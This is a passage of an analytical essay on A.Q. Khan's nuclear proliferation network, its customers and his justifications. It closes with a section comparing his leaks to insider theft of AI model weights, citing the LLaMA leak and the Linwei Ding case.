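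In late November Araghchi said that Pakistan and Qatar were still relaying proposals (Arab News, *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US*). Iran wanted the United States to lift its blockade of Iranian ports before Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. Iran would discuss its nuclear programme only after Washington had met Iran's conditions, while Washington wanted the programme included from the start. Iran's ambassador in Islamabad had already complained that Trump rejected an Iranian offer on Hormuz sent through Pakistan (Arab News, *Iranian diplomat says US, Tehran exchanging messages via Pakistan to end conflict*).

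Pakistan's border with Iran and Munir's access to Trump explain its role well enough. The Tribune argues that Pakistan also owes part of its influence to its historical connection with Iran's nuclear programme, but this is doubtful because Qatar plays the same role with no such history. Pakistan is not neutral in the region. In August it signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia and Turkey that treats an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Saudi Arabia is in conflict with the Iran-backed Houthis in Yemen.

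### North Korea: a second route to the bomb

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so, as Montgomery points out, Khan's help did not bring its first weapon significantly closer. His help did give the country a second source of bomb material. In November 2010, after years of denials, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a new hall at Yongbyon and told him that it held 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker saw rows of modern-looking machines through a viewing window but could not check whether they were running.

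Earlier clues had begun with the tubes that the German authorities intercepted in 2003. North Korea later gave the American government samples of similar tubes that carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Montgomery thinks better use of the first clue might have constrained the programme.

He thinks the North Koreans made better choices than the Iranians and Libyans. They based their programme on the P-2, the better machine, and quickly learned to make its parts at home, probably by 2009. They also had more practice at large weapons projects, since they were already making plutonium and missiles. Direct contact with experienced people may have mattered as much. Musharraf wrote that some North Korean specialists received secret briefings at KRL. If so, they could watch experts at work and ask them questions, while the Libyans mostly received crates and the Iranians relied on occasional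 meetings with middlemen in Dubai.

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published material, including state media photographs. In September 2026 it reported that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, and that an annex at another site, Kangson, had started work, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). North Korea began extending the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and had built the extension's exterior by late October. Grossi told the IAEA's board on 18 November that the expansion remained a cause for serious concern. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment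 facility* (2026). Nobody has independently confirmed how much uranium these plants produce, but North Korea is the one known buyer whose programme is still clearly growing.

### What the buyers would have done without Khan

Any estimate of Khan's effect on these programmes depends on a guess about what his customers would have done without him.

David Albright thinks the network's customers gained a lot from it. He and Hinderstein thought Libya, with the network's help, was four or five years from a working plant. How much time this saved depends on how long Libya would have needed alone, and given its record, it might never have finished. Iran had also looked elsewhere before it turned to the network, and those efforts mostly failed. On this view, the buyers would have kept failing without Khan, so the network saved them many years. The sellers made the same claim when one of Khan's associates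 told Iraq it could do in three years what had taken Pakistan ten.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig separates this kind of help from ordinary assistance, such as work on a power reactor. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he uses the term "sensitive nuclear assistance" only for bomb material, weapon designs and the technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The reasoning is that a state with such help can skip stages of design, avoid expensive mistakes and learn from people who have already done the work.

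Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, considers another alternative, in which the buyers build a simple centrifuge of their own. He argues that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help, and cites secret American and British studies that had reached similar conclusions. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In his view, technology had been a real barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. By then Khan was selling a design that URENCO had abandoned even before he stole it. If Kemp is right, the buyers could have built something simpler themselves instead of paying for a discarded design.

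His most striking evidence, which Montgomery repeats, is that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete, while home-grown programmes with simpler machines took two years on average. The Pakistanis had been working on a simpler machine of their own but dropped it for Khan's, which also meant changing all their other enrichment plans.

One weakness of the comparison is that countries that developed centrifuges on their own, such as Italy and Sweden, tended to have better industry and more engineers than Pakistan or Libya. Montgomery himself observes that states which seek help are often the worst placed to use it. Such states might have been slow with or without Khan, so the four-year gap does not show that his plans held them back. The gap also depends on what Kemp counts as complete, because Pakistan's machines were enriching uranium by 1978, two years after Khan founded his laboratory.

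South Africa's case supports Kemp's argument better. In 1989 Khan's associate Gotthard Lerch tried to sell centrifuge designs to the South African government, which thought the price was too high. South Africa had already built several bombs with uranium enriched by its own method.

Montgomery goes further than Kemp and argues that the Khan network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Part of his case concerns tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy. Soviet spies took explicit knowledge from the United States during the Second World War, and Khan took the same kind from the Netherlands. His plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Without knowing the reasons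 for those choices, a buyer could not easily diagnose a fault or adapt the machine to the available materials and workshops.

Montgomery also argues that the network made its customers easier to detect. They all used similar parts, so Western agencies learned what to look for, and exposing one buyer helped to expose the others. This led to tighter export controls, made sabotage easier, and let diplomats strike deals while Iran's programme was small and Libya's barely existed. He compares this with a world in which the buyers worked alone on simple machines that nobody noticed. Kemp found that secret centrifuge programmes are extremely hard to detect, which makes that world more plausible.

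However, Khan had been selling for sixteen years before the authorities seized the cargo of the ship BBC China, and they might have missed it if intelligence agencies had not penetrated his business. Lack of effort could also explain much of Iran's early delay, which Montgomery attributes to bad drawings. By its own account, Iran assigned only three researchers to the project before 1993.

His conclusion about Iran has also held up badly. The Iranians lacked tacit knowledge in 1987, but they eventually acquired it by practising on the same machines that had frustrated them. Michael Aaron Dennis allows for this in *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an essay in the CIA's journal about building bombs. His point, which also applies to centrifuges, is that a programme without such knowledge will probably fail more often at first and cost more, but is unlikely to stop.

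Khan's help probably mattered most to North Korea, which already had the people to use it, and least to Libya. Its value to Iran is harder to judge. The network gave Iran a direction and its first set of machines, but also years of trouble and eventually exposure. Albright argues persuasively that Iran had no better offer in 1987. But if Kemp is right about what states can do alone, an Iranian government that wanted enrichment badly enough could have developed it without Khan, perhaps under less foreign scrutiny.

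The two views lead to different policies. If suppliers' help is decisive, governments should concentrate on stopping the suppliers. Kemp thinks governments rely too much on controlling technology and should address why states want weapons, such as fear of attack and the wish for status. He notes that most countries able to make centrifuges have not built a bomb. The Wilson Center's profile of Alexander H. Montgomery records a related conclusion, that the difficulty of transferring nuclear technology leaves room for diplomacy and makes military action less urgent.

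### New laws and a security review

The governments that had watched the network grow responded mainly by trying to restrict supply. On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related goods. Pakistan, then a council member, voted for it.

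The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body acting without the lawful authority of any state. That fits Khan's account in his televised confession, where he said he acted without government approval. It fits the trade with North Korea much less well if an army chief approved it, because the resolution does not mainly prohibit sales between governments.

Pakistan passed its own Export Control Act in September 2004. The act punishes unlicensed exports of nuclear and biological weapons technology with up to 14 years in prison and also applies to Pakistanis abroad. A division of the foreign ministry has handled licensing since 2007. The army's nuclear secretariat also tightened its supervision of the weapons laboratories and began vetting their staff regularly. These changes address many of the weaknesses that Clary described. But Khan ignored an earlier rule that required him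 to get approval to travel, so the new law will work only if officials are willing to apply it to someone as powerful as he was.

The United Arab Emirates, where Tahir had repacked goods for Libya, adopted its first export controls after Washington threatened to require licences for many more of its American purchases. Albright told the Carnegie audience that the network had shut down, but that nobody was closely watching its middle-ranking members, who could start again.

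In the autumn of 2026 Pakistan let the IAEA review its nuclear security for the first time. Khammar Mrabit, Morocco's former nuclear safety chief, led the seven-member team, which included experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the team worked in Pakistan from 28 September to 9 October. It examined the laws and regulations that protect nuclear material and visited one civilian site in Karachi, where Pakistan's first nuclear power reactor has been shut since 2021. It found "a robust nuclear security regime" and recommended some improvements.

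Rakesh Sood, a former Indian disarmament envoy, remarked that Pakistan needed such certificates because of its reputation. He has a national interest in saying so, but the review was narrow. It dealt with physical protection, which means keeping thieves and saboteurs away from nuclear material, whereas Khan ran the laboratory whose technology he sold. The team also did not visit any weapons site, so it could not judge how closely anyone now supervises the people who run Kahuta.

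## Whether ending a monopoly justified the theft and the sales

Khan defended himself in public for more than thirty years, adding new arguments as he had more to defend. When he wrote to Bhutto in 1974, he cited only Pakistan's weakness against India. By 2012 he was arguing that Western governments had no standing to judge him. He cannot have invented a grievance he voiced in 1979 to excuse sales that began in 1987, but he may have invented one he first mentioned after his arrest to excuse them.

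### From India to the West

In 1979 Khan wrote to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* to attack the "bloody holier-than-thou attitudes of the Americans and the British", as the Nuclear Museum quotes him. He asked whether God had appointed them to stockpile hundreds of thousands of warheads and set off explosions every month. The whole world then had about 50,000 warheads, so his number was several times too high, but the nuclear powers did test that often.

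Some press accounts wrongly link this letter to the sales. Gancarski (2007), reviewing William Langewiesche's book *The Atomic Bazaar*, dates it to 1979, five years before Khan's first known offer to Libya, and treats it as an answer to critics of Pakistan's own programme. Khan had many reasons to be angry that year. Western newspapers had exposed Kahuta, and Washington had suspended aid. According to the Wilson Center, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, wrote to Western leaders urging them to act against Pakistan. Attacks on Khan's European suppliers also began, and the Pakistani government suspected Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Khan was defending the theft and the buying, but his complaint already went beyond India, because any country without nuclear weapons could have made it.

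Twenty years later he told Gul that fear of Indian nuclear blackmail had driven Pakistan to build the bomb. He also complained that Australians had protested against Pakistan's tests although Australia had once let Britain explode nuclear weapons on its territory, and said the same logic should apply to everyone. By then he had been selling centrifuge technology for twelve years, but he spoke only of Pakistan's right to a weapon.

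Reasons for the sales first appeared in 2004, in secondhand accounts. *Key Pakistani Said to Admit Atom Transfers* (The New York Times, 2004) reports that Khan confessed he had thought more nuclear states would draw Western attention away from Pakistan and help the Muslim cause. *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* (Broad, Sanger and Bonner, 2004) reports that investigators thought Khan wanted to defy the West, help Muslim countries, and make money. A senior politician told the reporters that Khan had said giving technology to a Muslim country was not a crime. In CBS News' *Pakistan Nuke 'Father' Confesses*, an unnamed official blamed only "personal greed and ambition", which suited the government because it implicated nobody else.

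In a January 2009 email interview, published as the Washington Examiner's *Q&A With A.Q. Khan* (2009), Khan stood by an earlier claim that the world had singled him out because he "broke the monopoly of the West". He added that if the Libyans and Iranians had possessed nuclear weapons, Israel would not have occupied Arab land for forty years, and asked why Israel could have such weapons and its neighbours could not. He also said that he had made his handlers replace the words "error of judgement" in his televised confession with "in good faith". This was untrue, since the passage of the speech that Playboy quotes contains both phrases.

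That August, after his release from house arrest, Khan went further in a television interview, Aaj News Television's *Dr Abdul Qadeer Khan Discusses Nuclear Program in TV Talk Show* (2009). He said that "we" had wanted Iran, as an important Muslim country, to acquire nuclear technology, and had directed the Iranians to Pakistan's suppliers. He predicted that "Iran's nuclear capability will neutralize Israel's power." According to Physics Today's *Khan cites help given to Iran* (2009), several experts thought his remarks were an unusually direct claim that Pakistani officials had supported an Iranian weapon.

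In May 2011, while NATO was bombing Libya, Khan wrote an article for *Newsweek*, summarised in The Express Tribune's *I saved my country from nuclear blackmail* (2011). He argued that no country with nuclear weapons had ever suffered aggression, occupation or a change of borders. He claimed that the bomb would have saved Iraq and Libya from destruction and kept Pakistan from losing its eastern half in 1971. By this reasoning, every weak country needs nuclear weapons, whoever its enemy is.

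The following year Henderson (2012), in *A.Q. Khan Speaks to Foreign Policy*, asked Khan whether he had any regrets. Khan replied by asking whether France regretted helping Israel get the bomb, or Russia helping China and North Korea. He complained of double standards, writing, "What is just for you may be a crime for me." He also said he had only done as he was asked.

The defence that Khan was following orders does not fit well with the defence that he broke the monopoly on principle. If he was following orders, someone else decided to break the monopoly, and he deserves no credit for it. The defence from principle needs an explanation of why his judgement was good enough to act on. His admirers mostly credit him with principle, so this section sets out the reasoning he never gave.

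### The argument step by step

A sympathetic version of the argument has five premises. First, a country or group of countries holds a monopoly on nuclear weapons or the means to make them. Second, this monopoly endangers other countries or is unjust to them. Third, giving the technology to a particular country reduces the danger or injustice. Fourth, one person may make that decision on behalf of everyone it affects. Fifth, Khan's dealings served the purpose of reducing the danger or injustice, not some other one.

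The argument has to work for each recipient separately, since a good reason to arm Pakistan against India is no reason to arm Libya.

### Whether there was a monopoly to break

The argument is initially plausible in Pakistan's case, because India had a kind of regional monopoly after its 1974 test. India seems to have taken more than a decade to turn its device into usable weapons, so its lead was smaller than Pakistanis feared, but Pakistan's leaders could not have relied on that.

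Khan's "monopoly of the West" is harder to pin down. When his interviewer asked him to explain it, he talked about enrichment and said the West had never imagined that a backward Muslim country could master such technology. But in the television interview that August, he listed China and Russia among the leaders in enrichment. The Soviet Union had been running large centrifuge plants since the 1960s, though most outsiders in the 1970s didn't know it. A small group of countries did control the technology, but the group included two communist states as well as Western ones.

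For Iran and Libya, the relevant monopoly was Israel's. Israel has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, but outside experts generally believe it has had them since the late 1960s, and no other Middle Eastern country has any.

The argument for breaking a monopoly fits North Korea least well. The country faced the United States, which protects South Korea, but it bordered two nuclear powers, China and Russia, and had a defence treaty with China. According to Playboy, Khan reasoned that selling North Korea enrichment technology did no harm because it already had plutonium weapons. If he was right about the weapons, there was no monopoly left for the sale to break.

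### Haves and have-nots

The complaint of injustice is the strongest part of Khan's case, and people with no sympathy for him have made it too. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the NPT's disarmament promise meant concluding negotiations, not just holding them. The five recognised nuclear powers have greatly cut their combined stockpile since the 1980s, but none has given up its weapons, and China is adding to its own.

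Perkovich disputes the comfortable view, common among analysts in nuclear-armed countries, that the great powers' arsenals do not drive other states to seek the bomb. He also argues that even if they don't, the unfairness weakens enforcement. Measures such as export controls and sanctions take money and political effort, which governments are less willing to commit when the rules favour a few. He finds a rough moral principle even in the excuses of Khan's suppliers, that either nobody should have nuclear weapons or everybody should be free to develop them.

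Perkovich doesn't accept the excuses of Daniel Geiges and Peter Griffin. He thinks people like them use such arguments to justify what they would have done anyway for money. Geiges, an engineer in South Africa, told Steve Coll that the equipment he was helping to make could produce material for only about one bomb a year, so the buyers would have needed two hundred years to catch up with Israel. Griffin said the nuclear powers wanted to keep the technology so that they could sell energy to everyone else once the oil ran out. Perkovich proposes that the nuclear powers take equity seriously, or else convince others that an unequal order makes everyone safer.

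Many Pakistanis thought Khan's actions needed no excuse. The Nuclear Museum reports that most Pakistanis regard him as a national hero, and Khan named several retired generals and politicians who had said on television that he did nothing wrong. After Khan died in 2021, the Pakistani journalist Khuhro wrote in *Spy Games* that Khan was guilty of the theft and deception he was accused of, and that Pakistanis should be proud of it. Khuhro compared him with Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American bomb secrets to Moscow, and with Arnon Milchan, a film producer who, according to Khuhro, obtained URENCO centrifuge plans for Israel shortly before Khan got his. He complained that Western newspapers do not call Milchan a thief.

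Khuhro's comparison works fairly well for the theft. Each of these men served one country that felt threatened, and Western governments have judged them by whose side they were on. But Khuhro credits Khan with breaking a monopoly without mentioning his sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Not all Pakistanis separated the two so easily in 2004. "A hero turns out to be a thief?" a government employee in Islamabad asked in *Pakistanis' Yearning for a Hero Eclipses His Misdeeds* (Rohde and Masood, 2004).

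The broken promise to disarm also gives Khan less support than it seems to. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the five powers had promised it nothing. Khan's customers had joined, and could fairly say that they had kept a bargain while others had not. But the treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, while Iran and Libya kept the benefits of membership and secretly bought equipment. The sales also did not bring disarmament closer, and at most would have increased the number of nuclear states.

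### Waltz and Sagan on more nuclear states

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether the world would be safer with more nuclear-armed states. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued that it would. Governments start conventional wars, he argued, because they expect to win with bearable losses, and they often misjudge both their chances and their losses. The risk of attacking a nuclear-armed state is much easier to judge. An attacker will be deterred if it merely suspects that a few warheads might survive its first strike and reach its cities, because no gain would be worth that loss. A small country can therefore deter a large one without matching its arsenal. Waltz expected new nuclear states to be careful, since many of them would be weak and would have the most to fear from a mistake.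 He favoured a slow spread of the weapons rather than a sudden one.

Scott Sagan of Stanford University replied that military organisations, which have their own habits and interests, control weapons in the way Waltz assumed governments do. Their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), sets out both positions. Sagan warned that officers tend to think war is inevitable and so may favour attacking an enemy before it is ready. They may also hide accidents from their superiors and follow routines that leave their weapons exposed. Strong civilian control can correct this, but new nuclear states often lack it.

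Khan's career is better evidence for Sagan than for Waltz. KRL, an organisation inside a new nuclear state, had its own interests and no effective supervision, and it exported the technology that was supposed to protect the country. Waltz's theory covers how nuclear-armed governments behave toward each other, but not what their laboratories may do independently.

### Four crises between India and Pakistan

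The Indian subcontinent is the obvious place to test the argument. India and Pakistan fought major wars in 1965 and 1971 and have not fought another on that scale, but they have come close to one several times since their nuclear tests in 1998.

The first crisis began in spring 1999, when India discovered that Pakistani soldiers posing as militants had occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back in two months of fighting that killed at least several hundred soldiers on each side, but did not send its own forces across the line. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after meeting President Bill Clinton in Washington on 4 July. Bruce Riedel, an American official who was present, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons for possible use. Pakistani officials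 have denied this.

Waltz and Sagan read Kargil in opposite ways. Waltz thought it showed that nuclear weapons do not firmly protect disputed territory but do limit the fighting over it. Sagan emphasised that Pakistani officers planned the operation believing their new weapons would shield them from a large Indian response. Both may be right. Under what scholars call the stability–instability paradox, each side may feel freer to start a small war if both think all-out war is unlikely.

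In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan and sent about half a million troops to the border, and Pakistan mobilised too. War seemed near again in May 2002, after militants killed more than thirty people, many of them soldiers' wives and children, at an Indian army camp in Kashmir. American and British diplomats worked to calm both governments, and the armies began to withdraw that October without going to war.

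India was less restrained in February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed forty Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Its aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, well inside Pakistan, in the first such raid since 1971. Pakistan struck back the next day, shot down an Indian plane and captured the pilot, whom it soon returned.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including Punjab, the country's heartland. Over four days the two countries attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles, and India hit several Pakistani air bases, one of them close to the army's headquarters. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied there was a meeting. A ceasefire followed on 10 May, and President Trump was the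 first to announce it.

A believer in deterrence can point out that all four crises ended quickly or without fighting, and that India, the much stronger side, never tried to seize territory. Without Pakistan's bomb, India might well have invaded in 2002. But the two countries also fought no war from 1971 into the mid-1980s, before Pakistan had a bomb, so the bomb cannot explain the whole peace. India has also shown less restraint in each of the later crises, going from staying on its own side of the line in 1999 to bombing Pakistani air bases in 2025. Four crises without nuclear use are too few to show how safe the arrangement is. Moeed Yusuf and Rizwan Zeb, who studied five crises for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that Cold War logic does not apply to the two countries.

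Khan's claim in *Newsweek* was much stronger than Waltz's, and it was false when he made it. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Pakistan attacked nuclear-armed India at Kargil. Khan knew about that war, since he told his television interviewer that Musharraf had sent him to North Korea in 1999 to buy anti-aircraft missiles for it. Two weeks before the article appeared, as *Dawn* pointed out, American forces secretly entered Pakistan and killed Osama bin Laden.

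The case for arming Pakistan is respectable but unproven. A reasonable person could have thought in 1974 that a Pakistani bomb would make another defeat like the one in 1971 less likely, and the record since then does not refute that. But there have also been smaller wars, which nuclear weapons may have encouraged, and there is now a risk of a very large war.

### Iran, Libya and North Korea

Waltz made the best case for an Iranian bomb. In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2012), he blamed much of the Middle East's instability on Israel's nuclear monopoly and argued that an Iranian weapon would restore a balance. Khan had said nearly the same thing in 2009. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA when it investigated the network, also thought Khan had ideological motives. In a 2008 interview quoted by the Washington Examiner, he said Khan had wanted to set Arab and Islamic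 programmes against Israel's, as he had set Pakistan's against India's.

But Khan sold Iran the beginnings of an enrichment programme, not a weapon, and a country in that position can alarm its enemies without being able to deter them. Waltz thought that if Iran stopped just short of a bomb, Israel would probably keep trying to disrupt its programme by sabotage and assassination. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran in two wars. Iran's leaders, not Khan, chose to stop short of a bomb, but nobody can say that his help has so far made Iran or its neighbours safer.

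Libya is a weaker case for Khan than it first appears. Gaddafi gave up his centrifuges in 2003, and NATO helped to overthrow him eight years later. A bomb would probably have kept him in power. But Western governments intervened in March 2011 because they feared that he was about to kill large numbers of his own people, and a bomb that kept them out would have left many Libyans more exposed to him. Libya had also invaded its neighbour Chad, and Libyan agents had bombed airliners. Waltz's theory might still predict that such a government would be cautious towards other nuclear states, but it gives no reason to expect caution towards its own people or neighbours without the bomb.

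In North Korea, Khan's sales mainly helped the government get round a 1994 deal with Washington that had been partly working and had frozen the country's plutonium plants. Khan sold North Korea enrichment technology, which, according to Broad and colleagues, it wanted as a more secret way to make weapons. If North Korea already had a bomb or two, as American intelligence believed, it had most of the deterrent that Waltz thought a small country needs. Enrichment gave it the means to build many more.

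Khan could not limit the effect of his sales to the countries he meant to help. Once he had shown that a private network would sell a whole plant, any government could go looking for another such network. Corera concluded that Khan had "lowered the barriers of entry for the nuclear game".

### Whether one man may decide

In Pakistan's case, Khan made only part of the decision to seek a bomb. Bhutto, an elected prime minister, had already chosen to build one, and he accepted Khan's offer. Khan chose on his own to betray his employer and the three governments behind URENCO, as spies for other countries have done.

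The sales are harder to justify if Khan made them on his own. An undated article in The Express Tribune accuses Khan and General Beg of passing nuclear secrets to Iran without telling Zia, who wanted to stay out of the quarrel between Iran and the Arab states. Beg denies approving any transfer. If Khan acted without Zia's approval, he set aside his president's foreign policy and decided for Saudis, Israelis, South Koreans and others who had no way to object. Hundreds of people at FDO, URENCO and KRL knew some of what he knew. If each of them may act on their own view of what the world needs, the most confident or least careful of them decides for everyone.

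Khan could answer that governments don't consult foreigners either, and that France didn't ask Israel's neighbours before helping Israel. That is true, and a fair reply to French criticism. But officials can object to a government's decisions, and later governments can reverse them or negotiate over them, which nobody could do with the decisions of a network in Dubai.

In practice Khan did not believe that an individual may share such secrets freely. In 2012 he told Henderson that Musharraf was a traitor for giving the Americans and the IAEA centrifuge samples and drawings "worth billions of dollars" while head of state. By Khan's account, he had committed no offence in passing on Pakistan's drawings himself. A family friend told Broad and colleagues that Khan spoke of the centrifuge designs as if they belonged to him and not to Pakistan.

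### Whether the sales served the purpose

Khan denied that he had ever sold anything or that money was involved, but the network's price lists and the payments from Iran and Libya show otherwise. Taking money does not refute the argument, since a person can believe in a cause and charge for it. But Scott Kemp told Playboy that Khan was "consciously selling junk", including incomplete or rejected drawings and broken parts. Someone who wanted Iran to counterbalance Israel had every reason to send it machines that worked.

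Khan's statement to the Pakistani authorities in early 2004 made the sales harder to excuse. "At no time did I seriously believe they were capable of mastering this technology," he wrote of the Iranians and Libyans, because they lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Five years later he said on television that an Iranian nuclear capability would neutralise Israel's power.

He had a motive to play down the danger in 2004, when he faced punishment. He also said in his confession that the equipment was old and discarded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Claimed Nuclear Equipment Was Old, Official Says*. International investigators replied that even outdated designs substantially help the spread of weapons. The network's later work for Libya does not look like a sham, since it involved a factory, thousands of new parts and, according to a Musharraf aide, a suggestion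 by Khan that two of his senior staff join the work in Malaysia. So he may have lied about his doubts. But if he told the truth, he was not trying to break Israel's monopoly, and if he lied, his statements about his purposes in either year are weak evidence.

Khan's secrecy also counts against him, because he hid the sales from most of the Pakistani officials who could have stopped him. Hiding them from Western intelligence does not, since any supplier would have had to do that. *From Rogue Nuclear Programs, Web of Trails Leads to Pakistan* (Sanger and Broad, 2004) reports that, while he kept those officials uninformed, his laboratory sent potential customers a brochure with his photograph and a seal reading "Government of Pakistan" on the cover.

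Some of Khan's other choices had nothing to do with weakening the powerful. His agent offered a bomb to Iraq, Iran's enemy. Khan also claimed to have helped China, one of the five recognised nuclear powers, with a centrifuge plant.

### Was India a customer?

Joshua Pollack, an arms-control analyst, suggested in his Playboy article that Khan's unidentified "fourth customer" was India. If so, Khan sold nuclear technology to the country whose threat had been the justification for his actions.

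Pollack's evidence is circumstantial. Only Iran, North Korea and India are known to run centrifuges similar to Pakistan's. In 2006 ISIS, Albright's institute, revealed that the Indian government had advertised in newspapers for centrifuge parts, and the documents it gave to potential suppliers described a machine very close to the P-2. According to a South African court document, Gerhard Wisser, who also supplied KRL, had provided specialised equipment to India since the late 1980s. Khan seems to have given his interrogators two explanations of how the design might have reached India. One was that his foreign associates had supplied both India and Pakistan without telling either, and the other was that Indians working for the Dubai business had taken it. Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that India's enrichment programme might well have its roots in the Dubai network.

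None of this shows that Khan sold anything to India. His associates had access to the drawings, made deals of their own and would not have needed his permission. Both of his explanations are consistent with this. Pollack reads them as cover stories, but an innocent man who had just learned that India's machines resembled his would also have looked for someone to blame. No payment, meeting or shipment connects Khan himself with India, no Indian official has confirmed a purchase, and Pollack admits that nobody involved is talking.

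The argument about motive is ingenious, but it can be made for or against a sale to India. Khan thought little of India's enrichment work and knew that India could already make plutonium bombs, so he could have told himself, as he did about North Korea, that a sale would change nothing. But he had also spent his life wanting Pakistanis to admire him for defeating India, and exposure would have destroyed that admiration. He may have sold to India, but this is unproven. It is easier to believe that the suppliers sold his technology to India behind his back, though even then his choice of partners would have helped the enemy he had set out to match.

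### Theodore Hall

The purest case of someone leaking nuclear secrets to end a monopoly is Theodore Hall, an American physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1944, aged 18. That autumn, on leave in New York, he and a friend, Saville Sax, contacted Soviet intelligence. Hall passed on information about the plutonium bomb, took no payment, and helped only the Soviet Union, which was then America's ally against Germany. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel tell his story in *Bombshell* (1997).

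Hall said half a century later that he had feared what an American monopoly might lead to after the war, especially if an economic depression brought an aggressive government to power. That danger was hypothetical, but the United States was about to have a real monopoly, and he meant his leak to break it. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, largely because the evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret. He later had a respected career in biology in Cambridge, England.

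Most of the objections to Khan's conduct don't apply to Hall, who had no price list, sold no faulty goods and did not arm two enemies at once. But the doubts about whether one person may make such a decision apply fully to him. He was nineteen when he contacted the Soviets, and he gave the secret to Stalin. The Soviet Union might have used the bomb to threaten others, and historians still argue about whether having it encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Hall thought he might have helped to prevent an American nuclear attack on China. Neither claim can be tested. His effect was probably modest, since Fuchs had passed on much of the same information, and the historian David Holloway estimates that all the spying saved Soviet scientists only a year or two.

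Hall had not acted out of greed, but he conceded in a written statement in 1997 that he had been immature and far too sure of himself, and that he had misjudged the nature of the Soviet state he had helped. Khan, whose customers included Gaddafi and Kim Jong Il, told Henderson that he had no regrets.

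## What the Khan case suggests about leaks of AI

Theodore Hall leaked because he did not want one country to hold the bomb alone. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI companies may employ people who reason as he did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that staff might be "ideologically motivated" to release the weights of an advanced model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model without its developer's permission.

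Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote. Some of the potential leakers they have in mind believe in unrestricted access to technology, and others think AI systems should be free. The three worry most that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. If the model could help make biological weapons, terrorists would have permanent access to it.

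Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with enriched uranium, and sabotage of a rival's AI project with the Stuxnet attack on Iran. The parallels with Khan himself, between his drawings and model weights and between his employers and AI companies, are inferences from his career and the literature on AI security, not findings from a published study of the two together.

### What insiders are known to have taken

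According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Journalists have since reported security failures at AI companies, but none seems to have included such a theft. A company might not notice a theft, or might keep quiet about it.

The closest thing to a precedent is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a copy online for anyone to download. Hobbyists were soon running versions of it on ordinary laptops, and Meta had no way to get the weights back. That July, Meta openly published the next version itself. LLaMA was weak by later standards, and no one has shown that the leak did great harm. But it took only one of the many people with permission to hold a copy, and the public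 still does not know who that was or why they did it.

The best-documented insider case concerns the hardware and software used to train AI models, rather than the models themselves. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI. From May 2022 he copied confidential files for about a year. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files at his trial, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and more than 1,000 in an earlier indictment, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's specialised chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. By the summer of 2022 Ding was reportedly discussing a senior post at a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own. One of that company's documents cited his experience with Google's system and added, "we just need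 to replicate and upgrade it", much the same boast Khan had made to a colleague at FDO.

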